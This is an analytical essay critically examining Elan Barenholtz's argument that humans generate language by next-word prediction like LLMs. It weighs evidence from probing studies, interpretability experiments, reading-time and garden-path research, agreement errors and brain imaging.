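One of Barenholtz's further tests gives Gurnee and Tegmark some support. He removed from Llama-2's activity everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. A new probe could no longer recover coordinates, but within countries its predictions still correlated with latitude (0.55) and longitude (0.53). When he also removed what the static embeddings could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains some geographic information that these embeddings do not account for. This information could come from richer word associations or from something more like a map, and Barenholtz says his comparisons cannot fully separate the two.

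He does not look at causal or behavioural evidence, which might help settle the question. Gurnee and Tegmark, for instance, found a single "time neuron" in Llama-2. Holding it at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. This is causal evidence, whereas a probe shows only that information is present. The largest LLM he examined is the smallest of the three Llama-2 models, so his results may not carry over to current models.

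For these reasons the paper does not claim that LLMs lack world models. Barenholtz's public statements are much less cautious. In February 2026 he published an essay called "The End of the World (Models)", whose subtitle refers to "the Illusion of the Internal Map". In the June note that links to it, he writes, "Generative models don't contain anything like a simulator or an inner scene." The current version of the paper is later than both, since it cites a document from late September, but it does not mention or withdraw the earlier claims.

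The note supports its denial by pointing out that no physics engine runs underneath a video model. That shows only that nobody built one in. Nobody built grammar into LLMs either, yet Barenholtz says that it emerges from training. A model of the world could emerge the same way, and his paper leaves that possibility open.

The note ends by suggesting that people may not need world models either. According to Quanta Magazine, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had already given up on world models by the late 1980s because he thought "the world is its own best model". A robot with sensors can look again whenever it needs to know something, but an LLM answering from text alone cannot, so Brooks's reason does not apply to it. The note's suggestion about people also seems to conflict with a reply in the newsletter comments, apparently by Barenholtz, that describes the loops between sensing and movement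 as "inherently world-representational and non-symbolic". If that is his view, he accepts that people represent the world, and step 2 is only the claim that they do not consult those representations when they choose their next word.

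## Whether people produce language as language models do

Barenholtz relies mainly on evidence from machines to answer whether people consult anything besides the words already spoken when they talk. In step 3, he reasons that continuing a text is enough to produce language, so it would be an absurd coincidence if people produced it some other way.

### What one working mechanism shows about another

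The computational linguist Philip Resnik warns against expecting LLMs and brains to share mechanisms. In his example, sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, so someone who inferred how dolphins hunt from how sharks hunt would be wrong. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report the warning in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to commentators on their earlier article. Resnik was not writing about Barenholtz, but the warning applies to step 3.

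Barenholtz's answer is that any other mechanism would leave the structure of text unexplained. His reasoning compares two hypotheses. Let A be the hypothesis that people produce each word by continuing the words before it, and B the hypothesis that they form a thought and use grammar to express it. Let E be the discovery that text has enough structure for a network to continue it. Then

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

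The left side is how many times more probable A is than B, given the discovery. E strongly favours A only if P(E | B) is small, so Barenholtz needs speakers with thoughts and a grammar to be unlikely to produce such structure.

Text would quite likely contain patterns that language models can learn even if people did not produce language as the models do. Grammar pairs plural subjects with plural verbs. People who know the same facts write "red" near "firetruck", and people who want information ask questions that others then answer. Similarly, networks can learn to continue records of chess games, yet nobody concludes that the players chose their moves without thinking about the board. *Dependency syntax as the simplest theory of grammar* offers one account of how grammar could produce the patterns in text. It reduces syntax to rules about which words depend on which, and speculates that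 LLMs learn these rules from text, as children do.

The success of language models trained only on text still slightly favours the view that people speak by continuing word sequences. If people do speak this way, words alone must be enough for some learner, whereas this is only plausible if people produce language some other way. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the success of neural networks surprised virtually everyone in the field. But the surprise was about how much structure a network could extract from text, not how the structure got there.

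Phillip Hart, the reader who commented on the iai essay, mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, a new language whose structure cannot have come from a corpus because its learners created its rules as they learned it. *Memory Isn't Real*, an unsigned essay that closely matches Barenholtz's views, suggests that language grew out of autoregressive mechanisms the brain already used for older functions. That could explain the Nicaraguan case, but it assumes that the brain works autoregressively, which is what step 3 is meant to establish.

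### Objective, algorithm and implementation

A schoolchild and a pocket calculator can both work out that 23 × 17 is 391. They have the same objective, finding the right product, but their algorithms differ. The child might multiply 23 by 10 and by 7 and add the results, while the calculator works in binary. Their implementations also differ, since the child uses a brain and a pencil and the calculator uses a chip. The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar three-way distinction in 1982, and much of the debate about LLMs and the mind relies on it.

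"Next-token prediction" describes an LLM's training objective and the form of its output, but not how the network computes that output. The network might look up common phrases, work out which noun is the subject, or choose the end of a sentence before the beginning. Critics who say that people do not "just predict the next word" and Barenholtz, who says that they do, may both be mistaking an objective for an algorithm.

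The linguists and neuroscientists Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call LLMs useless for linguistics. In their view the models analyse "flattened" strings of words by probability, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures, in which phrases contain other phrases. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can do both, as a probabilistic grammar does when it builds nested phrases and gives every sentence a probability. They add that people learn language from a stream of sound but can represent more than sound.

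This reply to Bolhuis is also a problem for Barenholtz, though neither side was discussing him. If a network trained on strings can contain a grammar, its success is not evidence that people speak without one. Futrell and Mahowald cite work suggesting that networks do contain such structure. In one early experiment, networks that learned to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Later researchers used the same training sentences with a different training objective, and their models learned a rule based on phrases. Because the same data produced different rules, this result also counts against Barenholtz's comparison of transformers to jello. In other experiments, researchers altered a network's internal activity and found that related sentence patterns relied on shared mechanisms. Futrell and Mahowald caution that an overly flexible method of analysis can find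 structure that isn't there.

Futrell and Mahowald take a position between Barenholtz and Bolhuis. They think that linguistic theory still gives the best account of human grammar, and that LLMs are model systems, useful as a source of hypotheses about the brain. Resnik asks them to imagine aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in the aliens' heads to match ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer that scientists would learn a great deal from the aliens even if the mechanisms differed.

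Futrell and Mahowald expect some convergence between language models and people, partly because of the contravariance principle, the idea that a harder task has fewer workable solutions. This would be a better basis for step 3 of Barenholtz's argument than an appeal to coincidence. Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language, which he thinks breaks down into very different subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald disagree, but they treat convergence as something to test, whereas Barenholtz takes it as his conclusion. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) also argue that machine-estimated probabilities are not enough to explain human prediction.

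Bishop and Cowley want to build on Barenholtz's theory, but they do not accept that people produce language as language models do. They argue that autogeneration describes a corpus, regardless of which person or machine uses it, and so cannot explain any act of speaking, even saying "boo to a goose".

### Planning ahead

People often know where a sentence is going before they start it, for example when they set up a punchline. This seems to conflict with a theory that each word comes only from the words before it, but LLMs also prepare for words they have not yet produced. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", activity corresponding to "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed that activity,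 the model instead wrote a line ending in "habit".

Barenholtz told a newsletter reader that next-token generation can take the future into account because it follows the trajectory of the text so far along "known pathways". *Memory Isn't Real* cites Anthropic's research but says it does not show planning in the usual multi-step sense, since each token still comes from a single computation. That describes how the program runs, but the couplet experiment showed that the model had represented a later word and used it to choose the earlier ones, which is planning even if each token comes from a single computation.

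Barenholtz's reply answers the objection that people plan. But if autoregression allows a speaker to settle on the end of a sentence and then find words that lead there, his theory is hard to distinguish from the older view that speakers first decide what to say and then how to say it. In the iai essay, he points out that people begin sentences without knowing how they will end. This sometimes happens, but the older view allows for it too, because a speaker can start talking with only part of a plan.

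### Listeners, learners and the human token

In the most detailed direct exchange, under "You're an LLM, deal with it", a reader experienced in language learning objected that learners try to work out meaning instead of predicting. The reader argued that if people do not learn a language by predicting tokens, there is little reason to think they speak that way, and wondered whether the evidence of prediction in people was just a sign of bad listening.

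Barenholtz answered that people do predict, whether or not they notice it. This is a fair reply to an argument from experience, because nobody can tell by introspection what the brain does in a fraction of a second. Someone can also try to understand a sentence and predict it at the same time. But we can't learn much about how a speaker chooses words from a listener's predictions, because the listener has to guess what is coming and the speaker may already have decided what to say.

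The reader then asked what the human token was, and whether Barenholtz's picture relied too much on written language. He had no answer on the unit, but he added that the details of tokenisation matter little in LLMs. Engineers don't have to worry about those details because they only need the system to work. A theory of speakers needs a unit before it can make specific predictions, such as where people will hesitate, because the next sound in a word may be nearly certain when the next word is not. Sign languages raise a further difficulty because signers use their hands and face at the same time, so it isn't obvious what the single sequence would be.

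### The behavioural evidence

In the same exchange Barenholtz listed evidence that people generate language autoregressively. The first item is that people produce and understand language incrementally. Every theory predicts that speech is incremental, because a speaker can say only one word at a time. An actor reciting a memorised script also produces one word after another. Theories of comprehension differ more, but incremental understanding is compatible with grammar. According to an article in The India Forum (2026), for example, listeners first group words into structured units and then make predictions within them.

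He also notes that effort tracks predictability. Researchers measure this with surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

People generally take longer to read words with higher surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. But rival theories also predict this slowdown. According to *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), leading versions of surprisal theory attribute the extra time to the effort of ruling out sentence structures or revising beliefs about them, so a reader with a mental grammar would also slow down at improbable words.

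Garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure, are a worse choice of evidence. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb until "fell" forces them to start again and read the sentence as "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". Surprisal computed by neural language models predicts only about a thirtieth to a tenth of the resulting slowdown. The US National Science Foundation article *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes an eye-tracking study with similar results. The researchers recorded people reading sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" and compared the recordings with predictions from several families of LLMs. The table shows the effect of the ambiguity.

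| | People | Largest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in looking back from the key word | 92% | 8% |
| Increase in looking back from the next word | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time spent rereading | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The LLMs predicted well how long people paused on an unexpected word when they kept reading forward, but missed most of what happened when readers got confused and went back. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) argues that this difficulty comes from changing one's beliefs about the sentence's structure, independently of the particular words. *An Existence Proof* claims in its title that some neural language models can explain the effect through surprisal, so garden paths may not rule out a predictive account. For now, garden paths are among the clearest differences between people and LLMs, though Barenholtz lists them as a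 similarity.

Evidence on agreement errors comes from speech as well as reading, so it is more relevant to Barenholtz's claim. People sometimes say "the keys to the cabinet is on the table", and he points out that such errors become more common as the verb gets farther from its subject. Theories that include a grammar explain them as memory failures, in which the speaker looks for the subject but retrieves the nearer noun. Futrell and Mahowald report that people choose the right verb form in such sentences 85% of the time, while GPT-2 gives the right form a higher probability in all but a few cases. The two measures are not quite the same, but the results don't suggest that next-token prediction alone produces the human error rate.

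Zipf's law is weaker evidence still. Under this law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one. The psychologist George Miller showed in 1957 that random typing, with the space bar marking off "words", produces a similar pattern, so we cannot learn much from the pattern about how people speak.

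Barenholtz adds that LLMs predict text better from left to right than in reverse, which he calls an "arrow of time". But Bolhuis and colleagues cite two studies in which models did about as well on reversed text as on normal text. Even a reliable advantage would be a fact about text and models, not about how people produce language, because speakers with a grammar would also produce text that is easier to predict in one direction.

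Barenholtz's essay on reasoning raises a problem for all these comparisons. In June 2025 Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that LLMs' performance collapsed on harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and that the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Barenholtz replied in *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not* that the models had learned this behavior from people. He argued that people take shortcuts and give up because their memory of earlier steps fades, and that the text they write carries the same limits. If he is right, LLMs can pick up human weaknesses from human text, so a shared weakness is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. He also notes that an LLM can hold a long context perfectly while a person's fades, which is a difference in how the two work. In a postscript he accepted that people solve such puzzles with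 visual imagination or pen and paper, and concluded that the limitation lies in language, not in language models.

Oh and Linzen (2026) consider it fairly clear that prediction plays a role in comprehension. They describe the data on how LLMs differ from people as very incomplete and call for new experiments on people.

### The evidence from the brain

Barenholtz also cites brain-imaging studies in which researchers fit a formula that predicts a listener's brain activity from the LLM embeddings of the words. According to Neurobriefs (2026), a neuroscience blog, two results from 2022 seemed to show that the brain predicts words as an LLM does. A word's embedding could predict brain activity from before the listener heard the word, and the prediction was better when the word was more predictable.

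Inés Schönmann and colleagues questioned this interpretation in 2026. Neighbouring words in natural speech are related, so brain activity caused by "firetruck" is correlated with the embedding of a later "red". Neurobriefs reports that the researchers found the same two signs in systems that cannot predict anything. The signs therefore do not show that the brain was predicting, though it may have been.

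Other neuroscientists remain optimistic about the comparison. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026), Nastase, Zada and colleagues draw on LLMs to argue that the brain may represent the different structures of language in one code spread across many neurons. But two systems could represent words similarly and still choose their next word differently.

Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, contrast older and newer connectionists, who explain the mind through networks of simple units. The older ones warned that fitting the data well never makes a model the true explanation, while some newer ones equate understanding a phenomenon with predicting the data. Guest and Martin do not discuss Barenholtz, but his imaging argument works only if predicting the data counts as understanding.

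An older imaging experiment illustrates why it would be risky to infer a shared mechanism from similar performance in a person and a machine. Participants learned both real rules of a foreign language and invented rules that no human language has. Bolhuis and colleagues emphasise that a brain network including Broca's area, a region involved in language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Futrell and Mahowald emphasise that participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. If both are right, the same people showed different brain activity despite performing similarly.

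### The paper he promised

One newsletter reader was willing to accept that he might be an LLM but was getting impatient for research that confirmed the theory and led to new knowledge, or at least an explanation of how it made sense of past research. Barenholtz called this fair and said such work was under way. Another reader defended him by pointing out that Darwin took more than twenty years to publish, but Barenholtz replied that he did not want to wait that long. He thought much of the evidence already existed and said he was trying to devise "killer experiments" that might test the theory more directly.

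He had also told the reader with experience of language learning that he hoped to publish a large compilation of the evidence soon, but he does not appear to have done so. *Elan Barenholtz*, his page at MPCR Lab, which he co-founded, listed no such paper in July 2026. It did list his study of static word embeddings, which tests what one can extract from language models and involves no human participants.

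The abstract of his keynote, *LLMs and the Brain*, gives some idea of what the compilation might contain. It compares features of transformers with brain activity that fades over time and with loops in the cortex. It also cites the limits of short-term memory and behaviour such as priming, in which a recent word or image influences a response without the person remembering it. Any theory in which memories fade, including one in which speakers use a grammar, would predict much of this. To support his own theory over these others, Barenholtz would need a result that they do not predict.
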